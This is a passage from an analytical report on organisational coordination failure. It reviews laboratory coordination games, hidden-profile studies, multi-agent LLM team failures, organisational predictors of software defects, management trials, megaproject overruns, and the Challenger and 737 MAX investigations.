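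Firms largely did not have to keep paying the higher bonus to sustain effort. When the experimenters cut the bonus after ten good rounds, 10 of 19 firms had the same lowest effort choice nine rounds later. Effort fell sharply where the bonus returned to its original level, but it stayed above where it had started. Waiting another ten rounds before first raising the bonus made recovery slightly less likely, because students who chose high effort gave up sooner when others did not quickly respond.

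In those firms, everybody saw all four choices after each round, so a student who worked 40 hours for nothing could see when a colleague had done the same. In *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) compared this with showing only the lowest choice. Firms recovered more often when members could see each other's failed attempts. Seeing all the choices made little difference to whether a successful firm stayed successful after the bonus was cut.

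Communication was the cheapest remedy. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) gave each stuck firm a fifth student as manager, who could change the bonus and, in some sessions, write to the employees. Raising the bonus slightly reduced the manager's profit on average, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. The most effective kinds of message raised profit by more than 30%. Elaborate plans over several rounds did no better than requesting a specific high effort level, reminding employees that everyone would gain, and assuring them that the pay was good. When employees could write back, their most useful messages advised the manager on how to address the other employees.

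This result is limited because four people is a small group, and Weber notes that large groups in other experiments had trouble coordinating even when they could communicate. But large groups can do well if people choose whom to work with. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Most of their communities ended up with large groups at the highest effort. Small committed groups formed first, and doubters who joined them became committed too.

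Mergers between groups that have formed their own habits can go badly. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer gave pairs of students a set of pictures of offices. One student, the manager, had to describe certain pictures so that the other could pick them out. Over 20 rounds, each pair invented its own shorthand and cut the time needed from several minutes to less than one. The experimenters then merged pairs, so that a manager had to direct an employee who knew a different shorthand, and the work slowed sharply. The students had expected the merged group to do better than it did, and they tended to blame the people from the other pair rather than the difference in shorthand. Nobody had resisted the merger or stood to gain from its failure. The Daimler and Chrysler merger had many incentive problems, but this experiment suggests that it would have had difficulties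 even without them.

### When nobody has all the facts

Players of the weakest-link game know everything except what the others will do. The engineers who designed the infusion pump had a different problem, because each group knew something the others needed. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members pool what each alone knows.

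In a simplified version, four people choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. All four people know B's four points, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees B ahead by four points to two, although the group's combined information puts A ahead by eight to four.

Stasser and Titus introduced the task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), which had groups of students choose a student body president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was split among members in a way that hid that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did, although members had time to talk and no reason to withhold information.

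Groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones, even when nobody intends it, partly because more people can mention them. If each person in a group of four mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that only one person knows comes up with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four leave it out, so its probability is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 0.76. People also arrive with a favourite option, and what they hear first tends to confirm it.

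Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that every member had than of the information that only one member had. The difference was about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups that discussed more of the facts that only one member knew made better decisions. Talking face to face or through computers made no difference, so a better messaging system is unlikely to solve the problem.

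These figures exaggerate how bad ordinary meetings are, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that each member starts out favouring the wrong answer. In most meetings, the facts that everyone knows support roughly the right answer. The pump was closer to a real hidden profile, since each group had good reason, from its own facts, to think the design was sound. Serious engineering faults that survive to a late stage may often be similar, because faults that one specialist could see are usually caught earlier.

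Groups do much better when everyone can see the whole problem. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq and colleagues had people assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and some students could not live with or next to certain others. The experimenters made the task harder by adding students, rooms and restrictions. More than a thousand people first worked alone, and later some worked alone again while others worked in groups of three.

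The experimenters compared each group with the best of three similar people working separately, which is a much stricter test than comparing it with the average person. On easy versions of the task, groups wasted time and did worse than that person. On hard versions, groups were about as fast as the fastest individual and earned more points per minute than the most efficient one, but their solutions were not as good as the best individual's. The comparison used elapsed time, in which a group of three could put in up to three times as much labour as one person. Even so, as this task became more complex, the benefits of working together grew faster than the losses from coordination.

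Together with the hidden-profile studies, this result supports a narrower, more plausible version of the claim about hard problems. Groups of ordinary people can solve complex problems, but they are much more likely to fail when the important facts are divided among specialists and none of them knows which facts the others lack.

### Teams of AI agents

AI developers now give part of their research to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as web search and code. An agent has no career to protect and can read 900 pages in minutes. If coordination failures in organisations come from human limits and motives, replacing people with agents might remove much of the problem.

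*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines failures in teams of agents built on large language models (LLMs). Human experts read 150 records of the teams' work and identified 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely on how to classify the failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The full dataset covers more than 1,600 records from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups: poor design of the system or its instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. Agents working at cross purposes accounted for roughly a third of the failures.

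Many of these failures would be familiar to office workers. In one case, an agent that handled a phone service had the required username format but did not pass it on to the agent in charge, which did not request it, and the login kept failing. However, a list of failures cannot show that teams do worse than single agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that discussed the work as equals, and a mixture of the last two. It tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from three families. All the arrangements had the same tools and the same amount of computing, so a team could not do better just by using more of it.

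The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at once, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a team also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. By the study's measure, agents working separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator.

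The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to these results explains only about half of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it, which is accurate enough to help someone design a team. However, the tasks last only minutes or hours, and newer models may do better.

Groups of LLM agents also have difficulty with hidden profiles. Li, Naito and Shirado, in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025), split the facts among several agents and let them discuss. In a later version with 65 tasks and 15 models, the groups found the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 81% for a single agent given all the facts. This suggests that groups can fail in this way without office politics, tiredness or fear of a superior.

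Replacing people with agents therefore changes coordination problems but does not remove them. Some become much smaller. A company cannot copy its battery engineer's knowledge into its firmware engineer's head, but it can often give one agent both specifications, and probably should when each step of the work depends on the last. It then does not have to divide the work among agents, and doing so is frequently a bad choice. Other problems may get worse. Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a developer that has them check each other's work risks a common-cause failure.

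### From a two-hour session to a real project

A typical session of the original weakest-link experiments lasted about two hours, and a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30. In such experiments, the experimenter can change one thing, such as the bonus, and leave the rest alone. They can therefore establish causes in a way that the history of a company rarely can. They show that people who share a goal and understand the rules can still fail together. They do not show how often this happens in real organisations, because the experimenters chose conditions that would make failure likely. Brandts and Cooper, for example, say that they wanted a difficult setting.

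Unlike the students, real colleagues can talk at length, get to know each other, move a slow worker to another job, or redesign the work so that one person's lapse does less harm. The closest parallel outside the laboratory is probably Continental Airlines in the mid-1990s, which Brandts and Cooper give as one of their motives for the research. The airline introduced a company-wide bonus for punctual arrivals, and in a case study Knez and Simester attribute part of its recovery to employees being able to expect the same effort from colleagues in other units.

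Results also depend on who takes part. In *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, Cooper (2006) had executives with at least ten years of work experience play the manager, and they were better than undergraduates at getting a firm out of the trap. In the experiment with messages, student managers in Barcelona did significantly worse than those in Cleveland, mostly because they wrote different messages. An average from one group of students is therefore an unreliable guide to what a capable manager could do.

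In other ways, laboratory tasks are easier than real technical problems. Players of the weakest-link game get a table showing exactly how their choices affect each other, while the pump's engineers did not know that the battery and the controller affected each other at all. In a hidden-profile task, the experimenter has chosen the answer, and the group's members together have every fact they need to find it. Researchers on an unsolved problem may need a fact that nobody has discovered, and they cannot look up the answer afterwards.

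None of these tasks is hard in the sense that the claim requires. A group at the bottom of the weakest-link game can see that it has failed, lose a few cents and try again in the next round, and everyone can recognise the best outcome, a 7. Nearly all the successful repairs used this feedback and the chance to retry. Groups raised their effort, watched what happened and adjusted. Two of Weber's four managers succeeded only because they could start over after growing too fast. An organisation with one critical try would need to have fixed its coordination beforehand, on other work, and no experiment of this kind has tested whether such habits carry over.

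## Statistical studies of firms, public agencies and engineering projects

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) is probably the most direct statistical test of the idea that badly coordinated groups produce bad engineering. It examined Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system with more than 50 million lines of code, which several thousand engineers worked on. The study used Microsoft's records of who edited which files and who reported to whom to test whether the way people were organised predicted which parts of the system would fail.

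### Faulty software and the organisation chart

Nagappan and his co-authors studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system. For each one, they counted the failures in the first six months after release and calculated eight measures of organisation. Three of the measures are simple counts of the current employees who had edited the binary, the former employees who had edited it, and the total edits.

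The other five measures show how widely responsibility was spread. One is the level in the organisation chart of the lowest-ranked person whose staff made more than 75% of the edits to a binary. The lower that level, the closer the binary's owner is to the work. Another is the number of divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits. In the paper's invented example, 32 engineers in three divisions make 250 edits to a binary, split 200, 40 and 10, so two divisions pass the 10% mark. The 32 engineers form 496 pairs who might need to talk to each other.

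Nagappan and his co-authors fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were failure-prone. They did this 50 times with different splits. For comparison, they also built models from measures that engineers already used, such as churn (how much of the code had changed) and coverage (how much of it the tests had run).

Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 4,855 functions from a large database product (*Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, 2015). The table gives both sets of results. Precision is the share of flagged items that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the model flagged.

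| Basis of the prediction | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% | – | – |
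| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | – | – |

Out of 100 failure-prone Vista binaries, the organisational model would find 84 and wrongly flag about 13 others. The model based on test coverage would find only 54, with slightly fewer false alarms. Information about who had worked on the code could therefore, on its own, predict failures better than information about how thoroughly the code had been tested.

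The database study is less favourable to organisational measures. They still predicted defects better than churn did, but a count of the bugs found before release did better than both. Only four of the organisational measures helped to predict defects, and one of them, the number of edits, barely did. Caglayan and colleagues point out that the number of edits and the number of engineers, which rose and fell together, may be measures of churn. They suspect that the results differ partly because they looked at single functions, which are much smaller than binaries.

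Even on Vista, bursts of changes to the code soon proved a better predictor than the organisation chart. According to *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2020), a later study of the system used them to reach about 90% precision and recall. The bursts may themselves be a sign of poor coordination, but they may equally be a sign that the job was difficult.

The main weakness of all these studies is in establishing cause and effect. Engineers from many divisions will work on a binary that does a difficult job for many other parts of the system, and that binary may fail often however well they are organised. Nagappan and his co-authors also tested each set of measures separately, so their table does not show how much the organisation chart improves predictions of failure once a binary's size and complexity are known.

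One plausible mechanism is loss of knowledge. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows, and only two of them had worked on the same binary in the previous release, Windows Server 2003. Physical distance seems to matter less. *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared Vista components built in one place with components built across several. According to a summary by Caglayan and his co-authors, the difference in failures was negligible.

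### Whether a product copies its maker

The Vista study starts from Conway's law, the programmer Melvin Conway's 1968 proposal that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If four teams write a compiler, for example, it will probably have four parts, and the parts will exchange data where the teams talk to each other.

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 empirical studies of whether people who work on closely connected parts of a system also have close ties, such as a shared office or employer. In studies of single firms and of whole industries, they usually did. But in open collaborative projects, most of them in software, contributors often worked on closely connected code without sharing an employer, a building or a boss, because they could all see the code and its history.

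The form of an organisation seems to affect the product it makes. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a comparison by MacCormack and colleagues in which software from loosely connected open-source teams was significantly more modular than software from commercial companies. People can change one part of a modular product without changing the others. Teams that rarely meet have good reason to build this way, although a project that is already modular may also attract contributors who rarely meet.

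Mirroring saves effort, because people talk mostly to those whose work affects theirs. It becomes dangerous when the organisation chart is out of date. The infusion pump's new battery cell connected the work of two groups that previously had little reason to talk, but nobody changed who talked to whom. Colfer and Baldwin conclude that in fast-changing industries a firm probably does better if its people understand more of the product than the parts they work on. For the pump, one firmware engineer who understood batteries might have been enough.

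A review like this can show that a pattern is common, but its 142 studies measure "ties" and "dependencies" in many different ways, and most of them are observational. A close match between a firm's structure and its product's design also doesn't make the product good, because a firm with a muddled structure can produce a design that is muddled in the same way.

### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

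In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether better organisation causes better results in an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms ran 28 plants in total and had about 270 employees each on average. The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to receive free help from an international consulting company and used the other six as a comparison group.

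Both groups received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The 11 treated firms then received four more months of help adopting 38 standard practices, such as regular machine maintenance, inventory records and daily meetings about quality. At the start of the trial, 19% of the factory workforce checked and mended faulty cloth, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL.

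*Do Management Interventions Last?*, a draft follow-up study by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), reports that 93% of the treated plants recorded quality defects before the trial, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them. The pump company's overloaded safety board had much the same problem.

Use of the 38 practices rose by about 38 percentage points in treated plants and by 12 in comparison plants, which received only the diagnosis. Defects fell by roughly half in the treated plants, output rose by 9.4%, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated that each treated plant gained around $325,000 a year in profit. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 per plant at commercial rates.

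The owners stood to profit from these practices but had not adopted them years before. The researchers think the main obstacle was a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the less common practices, and others did not believe that measuring defects would raise profits. Many said their quality was as good as that of other local firms and so needed no attention. This is bounded rationality in the sense used here, and it persisted because badly run firms faced too little competition to go out of business.

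The trial's main weakness is that it included only 17 firms, so one unusual owner could noticeably change the averages, although the researchers used statistical tests designed for small samples. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. In their 2011 working paper, Bloom and colleagues put the gain in productivity at 11% and the gain in profit at about $230,000. The firms were also volunteers. The consultants had approached 66 firms, and 49 did not take part. The usual reasons were that they did not need help or that senior managers could not spare a day a week. In the available data, those 49 looked similar to the firms that took part, but they may have been less willing to change.

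*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had abandoned about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. The researchers and the consultants had expected the plants to drop more. In an earlier 2018 draft, the treated plants' score on the 38 practices rose from 25% before the trial to 60% after it, then fell to 46%. The comparison plants' score rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 32%.

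Plants were more likely to drop a practice after a change of plant manager or when the directors were busy. An organisation's competence may therefore depend on a few people who can leave. The practices also spread from treated plants to other plants in the same firm, but hardly at all between firms. The researchers could not afford to measure long-run profits or overall productivity, so they used looms per worker to estimate that labour productivity was 35% higher in the treated firms.

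Weaving cotton is not a hard problem of the kind the strict and threshold claims require, because a manager can see an oil stain, adjust the loom and check the next day's cloth. The trial is good evidence that better organisation can improve results, and that badly organised firms can make usable cloth for twenty years.

### Autonomy and monitoring in the civil service

Much of what the consultants introduced in Mumbai was monitoring: more records, more targets, and pay tied more closely to performance. In the Nigerian civil service, similar-sounding practices were associated with worse results.

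Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, matched a survey of management in government bodies to independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects, 38% of which never started. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14% lower completion rate.

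Rasul and Rogger suggest two reasons for the harm. Officials have many tasks, and badly targeted incentives draw them towards the ones that count for their appraisal. Appraisals are also partly subjective, so officials can gain by managing their superior's opinion instead of the project. Wentworth's software developers responded to a bad measure in the same way when they stopped their program from reporting errors.

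The main weakness is again that the associations may not be causal, because nobody assigned management styles to ministries at random. A government may watch an office closely because its projects keep failing, or trust an office because it does well. However, the pattern does not seem limited to Nigeria. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same two associations across 3,600 projects in Ghana.

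The Indian and Nigerian results conflict less than they seem to. The consultants in Mumbai mostly monitored cloth, yarn and machines, which are easy to count, whereas the Nigerian ministries monitored people whose work required judgement and was hard to measure. Monitoring also increased autonomy in the Indian plants, because once owners could see what was happening, they let plant managers decide more about hiring, investment and pay.

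This is a problem for any threshold claim that lists "close oversight" or "strong incentives" as something every organisation must do well. A practice that halves defects in a weaving shed may do harm in an office that plans water supplies. Research output is surely harder to count than yarn, so a useful list would have to specify the kind of work it covers.

### Large projects that miss their targets

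Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of very large projects, has assembled the best-known evidence that organisations rarely do what they plan. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from dams and railways to computer systems. About 48% kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

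These figures depend on the targets, so they are weaker evidence that nearly all organisations are dysfunctional than they seem. A railway that opens a month late counts as a miss, and so does a good project with an unrealistic forecast. Many projects that missed all three targets still produced a working bridge or power station. The figures therefore measure how well organisations predict their own work, and only indirectly how well they do it. The sample also isn't random, since Flyvbjerg could include only projects that left usable records.

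Researchers disagree about why projects cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine cases out of ten, by 28% on average. They reasoned that honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink as forecasters learn. They saw neither pattern over 70 years, and concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg also takes seriously the explanation that planners are optimistic, and believe their own forecasts because they think about their project's plan rather than how similar projects turned out.

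Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, object that overruns are not evidence of lying. Many projects cost more because their sponsors changed what they wanted after the first estimate. Flyvbjerg replies that the first estimate is the right one to use because governments base their decisions on it.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that overruns can occur without lying or optimism. If every proposed road would cost 100 and estimates of 80, 100 and 120 are equally likely, the estimates are right on average. But if a government builds only the roads with estimates of 100 or less, those roads have an average estimate of 90 and cost 100 each, so it spends about 11% more than planned. The effect persists as long as estimates stay noisy and governments favour projects with low estimates. An average overrun of 28% would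 require much noisier estimates, or another cause in addition to selection.

Of the three explanations, misrepresentation is an incentive problem and optimism is a failure of reasoning. Selection happens even when every forecaster is honest and careful, although a well-run agency would notice the pattern and add a margin to its estimates. A high rate of overruns does not show how much each contributes.

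The differences between kinds of project are perhaps more useful than the headline figures. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, the average cost overrun is 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. Solar farms consist of thousands of identical panels, so builders can learn as they go and replace a bad panel cheaply. A nuclear plant is closer to a single attempt at a long chain of connected tasks. The nature of the work probably explains most of the gap, since companies that build solar farms are unlikely to be so much better run than those that build reactors.

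### Small and large research teams

Building a power station mostly means carrying out a known design, whereas solving an open problem requires new ideas. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to find out whether large and small teams produce different kinds of work.

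Their measure uses citations. If a paper opens a new direction, later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work that it built on. If it develops an existing line, they tend to cite both. Let $n_i$ be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, $n_j$ the number that cite both it and the works in its reference list, and $n_k$ the number that cite only those earlier works. The disruption score is then

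$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

For example, if six later papers cite the new paper but not its sources, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, then $D$ is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1.

As team size increased from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking, software by about 50 and patents by about 30. The pattern largely held when Wu and his co-authors followed the same scientists between small and large teams, so differences between the people who join each do not fully explain it.

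Later work has cast doubt on the size of this effect. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen and colleagues (2024) point out that reference lists have grown longer over time. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that later authors will also cite at least one of them, which lowers $D$ whatever the paper contains. After adjusting for such influences, they found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

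People also choose the size of a team to suit the problem. Building a particle detector takes a large team, and a paper that uses one to confirm an existing theory will probably score low however well the team cooperated. A paper can score high and still be wrong. At most, the study gives a modest reason to doubt that the search for new ideas needs a large, tightly coordinated organisation, though testing those ideas or building something from them may still need one.

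### How much organisation matters

Apart from the disputed figures on research teams, the measured effects of organisation are large enough to matter to any manager but not enormous. The consultants in India raised productivity by 17%. In American industries with very uniform products, such as cement and block ice, a plant near the top is about twice as productive as one near the bottom, according to figures that Bloom and his co-authors cite. One round of better management would close only part of a gap that size. None of these studies reports differences close to the several orders of magnitude that Burja describes.

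Moderate effects could still matter a lot on long projects, because they compound in Kremer's chain of tasks. Halving a mistake rate of 1% per step would make success over 1,000 steps about 150 times more likely, though the chance would still be only 0.7%. However, nobody has shown that what halves defects in cotton cloth would also halve mistakes in research.

These results support the weak claim, but they cannot establish the strict or threshold claims, because the size of an average effect doesn't show whether a condition is necessary. If 60% of well-organised teams solve a problem and 20% of badly organised ones do, good organisation has a large average effect, but it isn't necessary, because some teams succeed without it. If 2% of well-organised teams solve a much harder problem and no badly organised team ever does, good organisation is necessary, but its average effect is only two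 percentage points, which most studies would miss.

To show that something is necessary, researchers need to study many cases and find that nobody succeeds without it. If badly organised teams succeeded 2% of the time, a researcher who studied 100 of them would still have a 13% chance of seeing no successes. The researcher would need to study about 150 teams to bring that chance below 5%, and there have never been that many comparable attempts at the hardest problems.

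In the Vista data, about one in seven of the binaries that the organisational model flagged as failure-prone was not, and the model missed 16% of the failure-prone binaries. Some of these errors must come from crude measures, since a chart of who reports to whom leaves out friendships, skill and good sense. But even a perfect measure of organisation might leave some errors, because good engineers can keep a badly organised component from failing and a well-organised team can make a mistake.

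The range of organisations in a study also limits what it can show. If a hard problem required a standard of coordination that no weaving firm or ministry has reached, a comparison of weaving firms or ministries would show only gradual differences in performance among organisations that would all fail at the problem. A defender of the threshold claim can fairly make this point, but it also means that the statistics don't support the claim.

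## Investigations of failures

Statistics can show that badly organised work tends to fail, but not how a fault that somebody has noticed goes uncorrected by everyone responsible for stopping it. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct this hour by hour by reading the memos and questioning the people who wrote them.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, though its designers had expected it to close. An open joint could leave the backup ring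 with nothing to press against.

In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the booster joint's design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, apparently never received copies. Marshall reclassified the joint in December 1982 as having no dependable backup, but three months later NASA waived its rule requiring one. Several managers continued to believe that the backup would work in all but rare cases.

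Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. Thiokol later calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Managers therefore accepted some erosion. But on a flight in April 1985, gas removed 0.171 inches from a nozzle-joint ring that had never sealed, and damaged the backup ring too. A launch constraint is supposed to stop flights until somebody resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed one in response to the damage, but then waived it for six consecutive flights.

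One of the safety checks made damage in the joints more common. Before a flight, technicians pressurised the joints to see whether the rings leaked. This blew holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could later pass through them to the rings. After NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds per square inch, it was 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressure.

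Thiokol also tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. In a real joint, the backup ring had a fraction of a second to spring back. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and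 Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove it, because the data were thin and O-rings had survived before. When evidence is inconclusive, whichever side has to prove its case will lose, so this reversal of the burden of proof probably mattered more than any chart.

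Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the warning to the next level of management. Around midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, the head of the launch site, Aldrich and Aldrich's superior all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

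### How a breach becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the same record for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She introduced the term normalisation of deviance for the gradual process by which a breach of a safety norm comes to count as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In the years before the accident she found the same sequence several times:

1. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, such as a scorched ring.
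2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be greater than they had thought.
3. They examined the evidence, and found an explanation and a margin of safety.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, so the next review treated that much damage as expected.

Each review compared the new damage with the damage people had already accepted, rather than with the original standard, which allowed none. Every review included tests, calculations and signatures, so each one looks like responsible engineering.

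Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, because safe flights are evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than people tend to think. If each flight has a probability $p$ of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is $(1-p)^{24}$, which is about 0.29 when $p$ is 1 in 20. At the usual 5% significance level, NASA's 24 safe flights before Challenger could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

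Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why senior people did not correct the mistake. The division of labour and the chain of reporting can keep information from those who need it without anybody hiding it. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that NASA's projects had to log every anomaly and report it to his office, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly and so did not report it. The funding for new test casings would also have alerted him, but it went directly between Marshall and headquarters.

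At NASA before the Challenger accident, a judgement at one level that O-ring erosion was acceptable weakened the warning in several channels at once. The reviews could therefore fail from a common cause, much as cold and the opening of the joint could disable both O-rings together. A simple model in which each layer of management independently loses one warning in five leaves out this dependence.

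Some historians think the Commission overemphasised poor communication. In August 1985, headquarters received a long briefing on the O-rings, which described the lack of a good backup seal as the most critical problem but also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. Hearing more from Marshall might only have reassured senior officials further. The launch director and others testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of Thiokol's objection, but by then they knew that seven people had died.

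The usual alternative to Vaughan's account is what sociologists call the amoral calculator explanation, in which managers understand the danger, weigh it against money or a deadline, and go ahead. Vaughan at first suspected something like this, but found that actions which looked like rule-breaking, such as the waivers, followed NASA's procedures. Mulloy recorded his constraint and his waivers, and defended his reasoning in front of dozens of colleagues. Yet the Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because people under pressure may sincerely come to find the convenient argument more convincing.

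Calculation and normalisation call for different remedies. Heavier penalties might deter a manager who calculates that a risk is worth taking, but one who sincerely believes that the joint is safe has no reason to fear them. In the terms used earlier, calculation is an incentive problem, and normalisation is mostly one of bounded rationality.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

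MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft during development and let it depend on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing. Engineers assessed each change and found it acceptable, as others had with the O-rings.

A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the design of the Boeing 737 MAX and published its findings in 2020. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The aircraft had two such sensors, and after the crashes Boeing changed the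 software so that MCAS compared their readings.

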